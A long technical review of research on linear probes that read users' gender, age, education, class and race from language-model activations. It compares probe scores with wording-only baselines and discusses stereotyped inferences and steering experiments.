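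On texts that never contain the word, the probe scores 50%, as in the wedding example. Resetting its threshold for those texts would raise the score to just 66%, because the large weight on the first direction adds only noise.

Better training would not solve the problem, because the word is the stronger evidence in this dataset. The best possible classifier for these texts would score just over 95% overall and still be wrong in about 92% of the conflicting cases.

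The cue's share of the variance doesn't affect the probe's answers. If the model stored the word at a tenth of the size, with the noise shrunk to match, the variance along the first direction would fall from 1.1 to 0.011. The first principal component would switch to the gender estimate, whose direction has a variance of 0.75. The probe's first weight would be ten times larger, and its answers would be the same. A probe may therefore still use a word that has been removed from the leading components, although a penalty on large weights, which many probes use, would make a very small cue harder to exploit.

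A probe can even predict an attribute that the activations do not contain. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes classifiers whose training kept them from using a certain concept. They were trained on synthetic text and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A probe on their internal states still predicted the concept, because the states contained another feature correlated with it. The probe became more accurate as the correlation grew stronger.

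### Probes trained on role-played conversations

For *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues needed conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They found no suitable records of real chats, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations.

The instructions told the generating model to make the attribute show. For gender, they called for a conversation that "reflects this user's gender", and 28% of the conversations came from a version suggesting that users might reveal it in how they address themselves or their partner. That suggestion is likely to produce words such as "husband" and "wife". The instructions for age allowed users to state their age, and a third of the education conversations came from versions that allowed users to mention a diploma or degree.

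Chen, Wu and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. For a reading probe, they added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and used the activation at its last token. For a control probe, they used the activation at the end of the user's last message, with no sentence added. On conversations held out from training, the reading probes had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 and the control probes 0.91 to 0.96. These scores come from the best layer for each attribute, so they may be slightly too high.

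Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen, Wu and colleagues took as a sign that the reading probes did more than pick up the raw text. But accuracy would rise in the same way if the attention heads only passed on which words had occurred. The last token of the unfinished sentence is the same in every conversation, so its vector contains no information about the user before the first layer, and any it contains later must come through the attention heads.

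Comparing the probes with the model's own answers is more informative. When the model completed a similar sentence from a list of options, it gave the right gender in 86% of the conversations, socioeconomic status in 77%, age in 60% and education in 45%. Some of its failures were evasions. In one example, the intermediate layers favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it. The model therefore seems able to infer gender from these conversations. For education, the probe scored 96% and the model only 45%, so the probe may have learned something from its labelled examples that the model had not inferred.

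### Steering with the probes

Chen, Wu and colleagues made the control probes for steering, which means changing a model's answers by adding a vector to its activations. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they pushed the activations in layers 20 to 29 towards one group and then towards a contrasting one, such as female and male. GPT-4 then judged which answer matched which group.

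| Attribute | Steering success, control probe | Steering success, reading probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gender | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Education | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The control probes steered the chatbot better, although they were slightly less accurate as classifiers. One of the troubling effects appeared when the chatbot was asked about travel to Hawaii. It first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after being steered towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

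These results show that the directions affect the model's answers in ways that fit their labels, but the directions may represent only the words usually associated with an attribute. Adding a vector for "husband" might also make a chatbot answer as if its user were a woman, and GPT-4 would count that as a success. Steering the model along a direction also does not show how much the model relies on that direction in an ordinary conversation.

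### Comparing a probe with the wording

Garg asked how much of the probes' accuracy was available from the text alone. Suppose a probe scores $s$, the wording baseline is $b$, and the best score that the full input allows is $c$. The headroom is $c-b$, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

$$U=\frac{s-b}{c-b}$$

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the wording baseline, a negative value means it does worse, and 1 means it does as well as the input allows.

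Although the wording is the entire input, $b$ and $c$ differ because the baseline measures only what a simple classifier can learn from the probe's own training texts, whereas a language model also draws on its earlier training. For example, a published probe on Llama-2-70B explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world ($R^2 = 0.91$). The spelling of the names alone gave 0.61. If a perfect score is possible, the probe recovered $(0.91-0.61)/(1-0.61)\approx0.77$ of the headroom. For places within New York City, the probe scored 0.36 and spelling alone 0.33, so the probe may have relied on borough names and numbers in the text.

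For the demographic probes, Garg trained classifiers on the frequencies of single words, pairs of adjacent words and short strings of characters in the released conversations, without using a language model. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy with the published probe scores.

| Attribute | Most common class | Wording baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Baseline, user's messages only |
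|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the baseline's interval, and every control probe scores below the baseline. The largest advantage of any probe over the baseline is two percentage points, for gender. That validation set has 480 conversations, so the probe's standard error is about one point and even this difference could be due to chance. The headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, which makes $U$ unstable. It ranges from −0.24 to 0.27 for the reading probes and falls as low as −1.17 for the control probes, so Garg relies on the raw scores.

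The last column shows that the user's messages alone predict each attribute about as well as the whole conversation does. Clues in the assistant's replies therefore don't explain the accuracy of the predictions, even though the generating model was given the user's attribute when it wrote those replies.

Some of the cues may be specific to the synthetic data. When Chen, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check the conversations, it could not reliably determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it. The wording classifier, which reached 0.97, was trained on thousands of labelled conversations, so it could pick up habits of the generating models that a reader without the labels would not recognise as signs of education.

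Garg's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, and other researchers have had little time to check it. But the comparison is easy to repeat because it needs only the released conversations and standard classifiers.

### When another model writes the conversations

Garg also trained the wording classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those generated by LLaMa2Chat. Accuracy was 0.76 to 0.90, down from 0.92 to 0.98 on the pooled data. Garg concludes that some of the cues reflect the generating model's style rather than the attribute. The released data include no LLaMa2Chat conversations for the education attribute.

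| Attribute | GPT-3.5 only | LLaMa2Chat only | Trained on GPT-3.5, tested on LLaMa2Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The results for age and socioeconomic status support this conclusion, but the result for gender does not. A gender classifier trained on LLaMa2Chat's conversations scored only 0.77 on other conversations by the same model, so training on GPT-3.5's conversations instead barely lowered the score. A likelier explanation for the low scores is that LLaMa2Chat's users revealed their gender less clearly. The wording cues for gender that did appear seem to have carried over between the two models.

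Garg gives no probe scores for this transfer, although they would help answer the main question. If a probe trained on GPT-3.5's conversations scored 0.95 on LLaMa2Chat's, it would be using something that the wording classifier could not learn.

None of this shows that LLaMa2Chat lacks an internal representation of its user. Garg makes the same point and says that a decisive test would need data in which the wording does not predict the attribute.

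### What transfer shows about truth probes

A probe can also outperform a classifier that uses only wording. When truth probes trained on number comparisons were tested on translations, they recovered 94% of the headroom, while the wording classifier fell to chance. Garg found the same pattern in a second transfer, from statements about cities and their negations to negated translations. The published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99, and the wording classifier scored 0.50.

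Truth probes also fail when a cue's meaning reverses. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the wording classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because wording that had marked true statements now marked false ones. On these statements, the probe on Llama-2-13B was right 7% of the time, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time. The smaller model's probe behaved much like the invented gender probe on texts where the word conflicts with the writer's gender.

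Chen, Wu and colleagues ran the one comparable test of the dashboard's probes. They applied them, without retraining, to five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known from their self-chosen profile tags. Balanced accuracy was 0.85 for the gender reading probe and 0.70 for the control probe. Both are well above the 0.50 expected by chance, so the probes had learned more than the quirks of synthetic conversations. But Reddit users also write "my husband" and "my wife", and without a wording baseline for the same transfer it is hard to say how much the probes added to what wording alone predicts.

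The reading probe works on a sentence that asks for the user's gender, so its higher score could reflect an inference that the model makes only when something prompts it. The control probe comes closer to measuring what the model represents during an ordinary chat, and it transferred less well.

The dashboard also had a trial with 19 people, who asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the probes matched the participants' own descriptions 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. Every participant had a college education, and 17 of them were between 18 and 34. If the other two were under 65, always answering "adult woman with a college education" would have been more accurate than the probes, at about 86%. Over all turns, the probes were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

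The trial did produce some evidence that the probes follow something the model uses. The chatbot suggested dresses to one man, who had not mentioned his gender, while the dashboard showed him as a woman. Chen, Wu and colleagues observed several such cases, in which a probe was wrong about the person but agreed with the chatbot's behaviour.

### Earlier classifiers that failed on new samples

In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg trained a small neural network to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. They also trained it to remove information about the author's gender or age from its internal states, by penalising it whenever a second classifier could recover that information. A new classifier trained afterwards could still recover some of it.

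Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, repeated the experiment and tested the classifiers on other data. They distinguished three kinds of correlation between text and author. Some phrases, such as "as a mother", indicate gender in most contexts. Other words indicate an attribute only in a particular kind of text. For example, "bling" might suggest one age group in reviews of accessories and another in film reviews. The third kind is accidental and exists only because a dataset is finite.

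The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on the version of the network without the hiding step, where the attributes should have been easiest to find. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Test texts | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| New authors from the same Twitter collection | 56.8 | 67.9 |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | 50.9 | – |
| A separate Twitter collection | 51.6 | – |
| Blogs | 50.9 | 50.6 |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4 | 51.0 |
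| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.3 |

Almost all of the advantage disappeared outside the original collection, even on other tweets. On this other text, the classifiers for the network with the hiding step did better in only two cases, reaching 55.1% for age on blogs and 52.6% for gender on the tweets by 100 other authors. Barrett and colleagues also approximated the classifiers with a simple model based on words and phrases. In the version without hiding, a few phrases had most of the weight, and these had no obvious connection with gender or age.

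The original gender signal was weak and came from a small network trained on an unrelated task, so these numbers are limited evidence of what a large language model stores. They do show that classifiers can learn patterns that hold only within one collection even when no author appears in both the training and test data, as Barrett and colleagues ensured.

### Predicting an author's gender and age across datasets

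Classifiers trained directly on text have the same difficulty, even when they are meant to find lasting differences in how groups write. Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, compared online conversations with blog posts. They trained a logistic regression classifier on word frequencies, as well as several neural models, including a fine-tuned version of the language model RoBERTa. The table shows accuracy at predicting gender, for which guessing gives 0.50.

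| Classifier | Conversations, trained on conversations | Conversations, trained on blogs | Blogs, trained on blogs | Blogs, trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Logistic regression predicted gender nearly as well as RoBERTa on the dataset it was trained on, but lost most of its advantage over guessing on a different one. RoBERTa kept about two thirds of its advantage when it was trained on conversations and tested on blogs. Its representations may therefore contain signs of gender that do not depend on particular words, although they helped much less when it was trained on blogs and tested on conversations.

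Age classifiers transferred less well between kinds of text. RoBERTa sorted bloggers into three age groups with an accuracy of 0.76 when trained on blogs, but 0.38 when trained on conversations. No classifier trained on conversations did better than always guessing the most common age group in the blogs.

Chen, Roth and Falenska also compared features of style, such as sentence complexity and emotional vocabulary. The differences they found between women and men, and between age groups, in one dataset did not fully reappear in the other. Topic alone predicted the attributes poorly, but it influenced the errors. Classifiers often misjudged authors on topics that one group dominated. For example, a classifier might label a man as a woman if he wrote about something mostly women discussed in the training data. Such errors affect people who depart from the habits of their group, so a probe's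 average accuracy can hide who is harmed.

### Probes on real users' conversations

Unlike role-played users, real users usually don't say who they are. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, published in June 2026, tests linear probes on two collections of English conversations whose authors described themselves. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset contributes 26,521 by 1,220 people in India and the United States.

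The researchers trained probes on every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the activation at the last token of each conversation. They scored the probes by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each group and then averages over the groups, so a probe cannot do well by always naming the largest group. The best scores were around 0.4 with all groups included and around 0.7 on balanced pairs of groups, where random guessing would give about 0.5.

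Many of these pairs were chosen to be far apart, such as users aged 18 to 24 and users over 55, yet the scores are far below the accuracies for role-played users, which were above 0.9. The size of the gap is uncertain because the measures and models differ, but it suggests that much of the earlier accuracy came from the way the conversations were written.

In later layers, the probes beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common answer, except for education in PRISM when all groups were included. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict, which makes sense because it affects how people write. The study does not compare the probes with a baseline that uses only the wording, so a score of 0.7 could reflect the user's vocabulary, the subject of the conversation or an inference about the user.

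Garg's framework helps to explain why both kinds of data are uninformative. Headroom, the gap between the wording baseline and the best possible score, can disappear because the baseline rises, as it did with the role-played users, or because the input contains so little information about the user that the best possible score falls. A short chat about holiday plans may contain hardly any evidence of the user's education, and a low probe score would then be weak evidence about the model. The best possible score for these conversations is unknown, so the low results do not show that Gemma and Llama fail to represent their users.

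### Topic as a proxy for the user

The topic of a conversation affects many of its words and can act as a surface cue. In PRISM, where people chose their own topics, women were more likely than men to discuss travel and managing relationships, and younger users were more likely to discuss looking for work. A probe could use these tendencies to predict gender or age without detecting anything else about the person.

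Topic also affects what models tell users. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* added questions about salaries, medical care, law, politics and government benefits to the end of each conversation, then used regression to find what best predicted the answers from Llama, Gemma and a Qwen model. The predictors included topic, the users' demographics and many features of the language, such as emotion, politeness and readability. Topic was generally the strongest. In the Community Alignment Dataset, the regression explained 78% of the variance in the salaries that Llama recommended. The recommended salaries were higher after conversations about luxury travel and lower after ones about budgets or job hunting.

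A direct comparison in PRISM separates topic from group membership. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended in two users' conversations.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added between $173 and $194 to the difference in recommended salary, while changing the group added at most $25. Differences between groups were small even where they were statistically significant. In those cases, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342, while individual conversations differed by up to $20,000.

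Differences in topic can still produce differences between groups. Younger users discuss job hunting more often, and those conversations lead to lower salary recommendations, which helps explain why younger users received slightly lower ones. When the researchers added topic to regressions that already included demographics, the influence of the demographic features fell by about 15%, so topic explains some of the small demographic effect but not most of it.

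This makes it harder to use a probe to explain biased answers. A probe that detects topic could correctly predict that a user is young, and its output could correlate with lower salary recommendations, even if the model never inferred the user's age. Most conversations in the Community Alignment Dataset began with one of 560 prepared openings, which limits how much the choice of subject can reveal. Gemma's probes still beat the simple baselines on this dataset in later layers, but their scores stayed around 0.3 with all groups included. Some of this remaining signal may also come from topic, because users could write their own openings in about a quarter of the conversations.

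## How single words move a demographic probe

Real conversations differ in subject, style and vocabulary all at once, so a probe's score on them can't show which words it depends on. A minimal pair can, because its two texts differ in a single edit. If the edit changes a message's activation from $x$ to $x'$, the output of a linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ changes by

$$s(x')-s(x)=w^\top(x'-x)$$

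The offset cancels, so the change measures the effect of the edit even if the probe leans towards one answer on every message.

### Emoji, price words and grammar

*What gives you away*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies this method to probes for a user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood. The probes follow the design of Chen, Wu and colleagues but work on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The author made 520 minimal pairs from 48 neutral messages on everyday topics such as travel, cooking and tech support, changing one feature at a time. The edits included adding an emoji, slang or a price word, and changing the spelling or grammar.

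Emoji had the clearest effect on the gender probe. The post ranks edits by z-scores, which compare an edit's effect with that of random edits. Emoji scored 23.4, ahead of explicit statements about the user (14.2), emotional framing (11.8), slang (8.9) and changes to spelling or punctuation (7.0). On average, an emoji shifted the probe's output by 0.62, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. An explicit statement can still have a larger effect than an emoji. For example, the phrase "As a dad of three" shifted the same probe's output by about 2.8.

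One emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. The probe already classified most neutral messages as male, so few could have changed from female to male. Moving the emoji from the end of the message to the middle preserved 89% of its effect on predicted gender and socioeconomic status. Its closeness to the final token, where the probe operates, therefore explains little of the effect.

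Words about price changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 27% of pairs. Luxury terms such as "five-star" did so in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget terms such as "cheapest" in only 1 of 16. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 200 tries. The author suggests that the model's training may have treated the two kinds of word differently. The message's starting point may matter as much, because a message already near the boundary of a higher class needs only a small change to cross it.

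More complex grammar raised the education estimate. Typos, missing capitals and missing punctuation mostly lowered it, changing the predicted level in 7% to 8% of pairs. Expanding contractions or switching from American to British spelling had almost no effect on any of the five probes, so the probes don't respond to every change of wording.

The author then trained new probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and repeated all 520 pairs. Across the 50 combinations of edit and attribute, the effects had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with those in the first model. The sizes of the effects varied more. For example, the z-score for emoji and gender was 22.4 in Gemma but just under 10 in the other two models.

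This agreement could come from the probes' training data or from the models. Garg found that wording alone predicts the labels in Chen, Wu and colleagues' dataset of conversations about as well as the probes do. If the new probes were trained on the same conversations, they could have learned the same wording cues whichever model supplied the activations.

*It's How You Ask* (2026), another study of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, also found writing style easier to decode than a name. Its probes used activations averaged over a whole message. They distinguished styles associated with women from styles associated with men with over 0.975 accuracy, whichever gender the name at the end of the message suggested, but predicted the gender of the name itself with at most 0.717 accuracy. Averaging favours style because a style can affect many tokens, while a signature affects only a few.

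### Single phrases in log-odds

*What gives you away* also reports the gender probe's readings for a few single phrases. A probability $p$ compresses differences near 0 and 1, so the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, allow a fairer comparison. For a linear probe, the log-odds equal the output $s$.

| Message | Probability of "male" | Log-odds | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.94 | 2.75 | – |
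| "My husband and I" | 0.97 | 3.48 | +0.72 |
| "My wife and I" | 0.95 | 2.94 | +0.19 |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 5.52 | +2.77 |
| "As a mum of three" | about 0.5 | about 0 | about −2.75 |

"Dad" and "mum" moved the probe by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions. The seemingly absurd reading of 0.5 for a mother of three results from a large shift towards "female" from a starting point far on the male side.

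The male starting point could come from the probe or from the model. The model has a male default of its own, since it answered "male" 78% of the time when the author asked for the user's gender after one neutral message. The probe's default was stronger, at 85%. The probe can be biased even though its training data contained equal numbers of women and men, which was the author's reason for doubting it. That balance only helps to place the boundary among the training conversations, which were written to reflect the user's gender. A message with no sign of gender can fall on either side, as the wedding example showed.

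The readings for "husband" and "wife" need more caution. The author at first warned that they came from single phrases, not distributions, that they were very close, and that their order might not hold up. Because the readings were rounded, the gap between their log-odds could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.82. After further tests, the author reported that "My husband and I" consistently gave a more male reading than "My wife and I", by about 0.56, but that "I have a husband" gave a female reading.

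In these tests, the direction of the effect of "husband" depended on the phrasing, which the simplest account of a word artefact cannot explain. That account fits the wedding example, in which "husband" added the same vector everywhere and always pushed the probe towards "woman". The instructions behind Chen, Wu and colleagues' conversations probably linked the word with female users too. The author suggests that the model partly attaches the gender of anyone mentioned to the user. Mentioning a brother, a sister or someone with a gendered name had a similar effect to mentioning a spouse, but a larger one. If the suggestion is right, "husband" would give the model two opposing signals, that the text mentions a man and that its writer is probably a woman, and the phrasing would determine which was stronger.

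### Probes trained on explicit self-descriptions

One way to keep stray cues out of a probe is to train it on users who state their attributes outright. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reported doing this in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (December 2025), using four models: Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B. They created 2,500 prompts in which users stated their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), and 500 ordinary questions that revealed nothing about the user.

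Each self-description also mentioned someone with different attributes, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." The researchers included this control to make the probes distinguish the user from other people in the message. They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages and trained probes on the last token's activation.

AUC measures performance as the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5. Averaged over the three attributes, AUC was 0.990 to 0.999 for the three larger models and 0.921 for OLMo.

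The probes also responded to clues that appeared in none of these self-descriptions. When users gave only a first name, the Magistral probe separated common men's names from common women's names with an AUC of 0.989. For last names most common among Black Americans versus those most common among White Americans, the AUC was 0.984. Across 50 occupations, the gender probe's output correlated with the share of women in each job at 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The class probe's output correlated less strongly with hourly wages, at 0.40 to 0.70.

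Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the probes with the judgements of 398 Americans, who rated items such as golf, beer and opera on scales of gender, race and class. The GPT-OSS probes ordered about 80% of pairs of items the same way people did for gender and race, and 68% for class. The class probe was close to chance on clothes and music, at 51% and 53%.

### Does the third-party control exclude token pairs?

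Mentioning other people should stop a probe from just detecting the word "woman" anywhere in a message, but the probe may still respond to the token pair "I'm" and "woman". This argument is based on the design rather than on measurements.

The messages "I'm a woman, my neighbour is a man" and "I'm a man, my neighbour is a woman" contain exactly the same words. A classifier that adds up one weight per word must give them the same score, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding a weight for "I'm" followed by "woman" can let it get both right. Attention heads can pass on information about which word followed "I'm", so a probe on the activations could also learn this pair, even if the model had formed no general estimate of the user's gender.

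The control may also be weaker than it seems. In the example about the rich neighbour, the two people differ explicitly only in wealth, so the word "woman" alone reveals the user's gender. Suppose that only a third of the prompts mentioned both genders. A single-word classifier would separate the two groups perfectly except when both texts in a comparison came from that third, where it would tie. Its AUC would be

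$$1-\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac13\approx0.94$$

The probes on the three larger models scored higher than this, but those on OLMo did not.

The results for names are strong evidence against the narrow version of the argument. A probe that responded only to "I'm" and "woman" would do no better than chance when a user introduced herself as Molly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that performance stayed high when users revealed their gender through a family role, such as "as a mother" or "as a husband". The probe must be using something that "woman", "mother" and "Molly" have in common.

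That common element could still be the meaning of the words. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes a gender direction built in four language models with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method. The direction came from a list of words, not from users, but it also captured the gender associated with first names. A probe could therefore transfer from "I'm a woman" to "I'm Molly" by detecting a word with a female meaning near "I'm".

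A harder test describes the user indirectly and uses the explicit gender word for someone else. In one of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's validation prompts, a pregnant user says that a poor Black man gave up his seat for her. They report that performance remained high on prompts designed to make the probes confuse the user with a third party, but they give no separate score for those prompts. If their probes are unaffected by the man in the prompt and the probes in *What gives you away* respond to a user's brother, the training data may explain part of the difference. The two studies also used different models and prompts.

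### Stereotypes that the probe never saw in training

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández point out that the role-played conversations from Chen, Wu and colleagues conveyed users' attributes mostly through stereotypes. A probe trained on such conversations learns the stereotypes along with the labels, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether the model itself makes the same associations. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore trained their probes only on introductions that either stated an attribute or gave no information, such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions."

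In all three models, the probes reached 100% accuracy on these introductions within the first half of the layers. This score means little by itself, because the introductions contain the answer. For a more useful test, the researchers applied the same probes to conversations with a neutral introduction and stereotyped topics. For example, users asked about a favourite food or hobby, and the researchers filled in items that social science studies link with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

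By the end of these conversations, the Gemma 2 9B probe predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time when the topics were stereotypically Asian, compared with 7.4% when they were neutral. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The probes' training data contained no labelled examples of "miso soup", so the association must have come from the model's activations.

The probes sometimes followed stereotyped topics over what users had said about themselves. For white users with interests stereotyped as belonging to another race, the Gemma probe predicted the stereotyped race more often than the stated one. The Llama probe was affected mainly by gender stereotypes and predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of these conversations.

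Two checks did not depend on the probes. One measured which group the model assigned the highest probability as the ending of an unfinished sentence about the user, and stereotypes significantly affected this too. The other asked the model for advice or creative writing. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, Llama set a story about a festival "from my culture" among Korean street food and K-pop. But when users asked directly about their race or another attribute, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers.

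### Race labels, languages and countries

In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (January 2026), Hu, Li and Gao trained separate probes on explicit and indirect cues to race in sentences from clinical notes. Explicit cues named a patient's race, while indirect cues mentioned a language or country, as in "Pt required a Spanish interpreter". The researchers interpreted each probe by the output words that its direction promoted.

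The probes trained on labels promoted words such as "Asian" and "African". Those trained on languages and countries promoted "Haiti" and "Caribbean" for Black patients, and "Russia" and "Moscow" for White patients in all three models tested. Russian was the most common language mentioned for White patients in this dataset of hospital notes, so the direction named "White" had picked up a pattern specific to the dataset.

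The directions were not completely separate, since some neurons appeared for both kinds of probe, including one in Llama-3.1-8B that promoted "African" and "Afro". But Hu and colleagues kept only neurons whose promoted words clearly matched the group, so it's no surprise that the neurons they list have fitting names.

### When a gendered concept is merely nearby

A probe that responds to a user's brother makes a mistake similar to one that language models make in their answers. In *Guilt by Association* (October 2026), Chen, West and Gonen studied semantic leakage, in which a word in the prompt influences an answer to which it should be irrelevant. For example, a model might link Michael's favourite food to koalas because Henry likes koalas. Across nine models, the effect persisted when the two sentences were about different people, and it became stronger in four of the models.

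Chen, West and Gonen then tested 124 concepts associated with women or men, such as cosmetics stores and hardware stores. The models had to guess a person's gender. In the direct condition, the person "shopped at a cosmetics store". In the indirect condition, the person "walked past" one. In the control, the person was just walking down the street.

In the indirect condition, where someone only walks past or otherwise encounters something, concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the effect was 73% as large as in the direct condition, where the person engages with the thing. For four of the models, the researchers also measured the log-odds that the next word would be female, such as "She", rather than male, such as "He". These log-odds moved in the stereotyped direction by an average of 0.81 in the direct condition and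 0.66 in the indirect one, so the indirect shift was 81% as large. A shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds.

The controls were not perfectly matched, and gender-neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also shifted the models slightly towards female words. That shift can't explain the average result, because the average counts shifts towards "male" as positive for concepts associated with men. However, the prompts were short and gave the models almost nothing else to predict gender from, and they were about "someone" in a sentence rather than the user.

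Given these results, the probe's response to "brothers" and "sisters" may accurately reflect a model that does not distinguish the user's gender from that of other people in the text.

### An artefact of the probe or an inference by the model

When a word changes a demographic probe's prediction, the probe may have learned the link between word and attribute from its training labels. Suppose the role-played women in Chen, Wu and colleagues' conversations used more emoji than the men. A probe could learn to treat emoji as evidence that the user is female even if the model only recorded that an emoji was present, which would be an artefact of the probe. If the model had learned from its training text to associate emoji with women, and its estimate of the user changed accordingly, the same change in the probe's prediction would reflect a stereotyped inference by the model. The prediction could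 be wrong about the user in either case.

The miso soup result is better evidence of an association in the model than the emoji result, because the probes' training data contained no such stereotypes and the model's own word probabilities moved too. For emoji, the evidence in *What gives you away* is agreement between four models, whose probes may have shared training data, and one conversation in which the chatbot's answer changed. The model's own answers account for much of the male default, but the difference between 85% and 78% may come from the probe.

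An association in the model is still not necessarily a belief about the user. Llama might have written about Korean street food because the conversation mentioned Asian food, just as a model might mention eucalyptus after koalas. The same uncertainty applies to career advice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". When its stored notes on the user mentioned a sport, however, it recommended stereotypically male jobs in 82.7% of cases if the sport was associated with men and 62.5% if it was associated with women. GPT-5 may have inferred the user's gender from the sport, or the sport may have made certain jobs seem more suitable without any such inference.

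*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses a method that needs no probe. Its infobox task makes the model write down the user's gender, and the researchers trace that word back through individual neurons to the user's message. Because the trace starts from the model's own answer, a probe's training labels cannot distort it. But the task requires an answer, and the model might not make the same inference in an ordinary chat. A crossed design, which varies the word and the attribute independently, is another way to separate their effects.

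### Why steering does not settle the matter

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also steered models along their probes' directions. They asked the models whether the user's first name was Luna or Max, whether their parents came from France or Nigeria, and whether they lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan. The answers shifted steadily as the researchers added more of the gender, race or class direction. But as with the dashboard's steering results, a direction made from gendered words could have had the same effect.

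Suppose that the probe's direction is a mixture, $w=c_1u+c_2v$, where $u$ represents the user's gender and $v$ represents words with a female meaning. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's preference for "Luna" over "Max", meaning how quickly that preference changes as the activation moves in each direction. For small steering strengths $\alpha$, adding $\alpha w$ changes the preference by about

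$$\alpha\,g^\top w=\alpha\,(c_1\,g^\top u+c_2\,g^\top v)$$

Even if $c_1$ is zero, steering still works as long as female words make "Luna" more likely, which they probably do. A successful result therefore measures only the sum of the two terms.

Steering vectors made from lists of words change what models write. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) gave a model lists of clues for pairs of words such as "treasury" and "bank". One list for "bank" contained "money", "finance", "teller" and "account", while a list for "treasury" replaced the last two with "bonds" and "reserve". The vector for each pair was the difference between the average activations for its two sets of lists. In Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors moved sentences that suited the first word of a pair towards the second, with an average score of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.18 for unrelated sentences.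 In a smaller set of experiments, vectors from similar lists made a model less inclined to flatter its user.

A vector made from the words' raw input embeddings worked much worse. On sentences that already suited the target word, it scored 0.43, compared with 1.28 for the clue lists, and it disrupted the text more. Successful steering therefore probably requires more than a token's identity, but a word's meaning in context may be enough.

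In *What Kind of User Are You* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues steered models on 120 user requests and found the same effects as when they stated the user's attribute in the prompt. The prices of suggested items also changed gradually as they adjusted the direction for socioeconomic status. But stating that a user is a woman puts the word "woman" into the prompt, and both steering and prompting could work through the meaning of that word. Their matching effects therefore don't show that either one works through a separate representation of the user.

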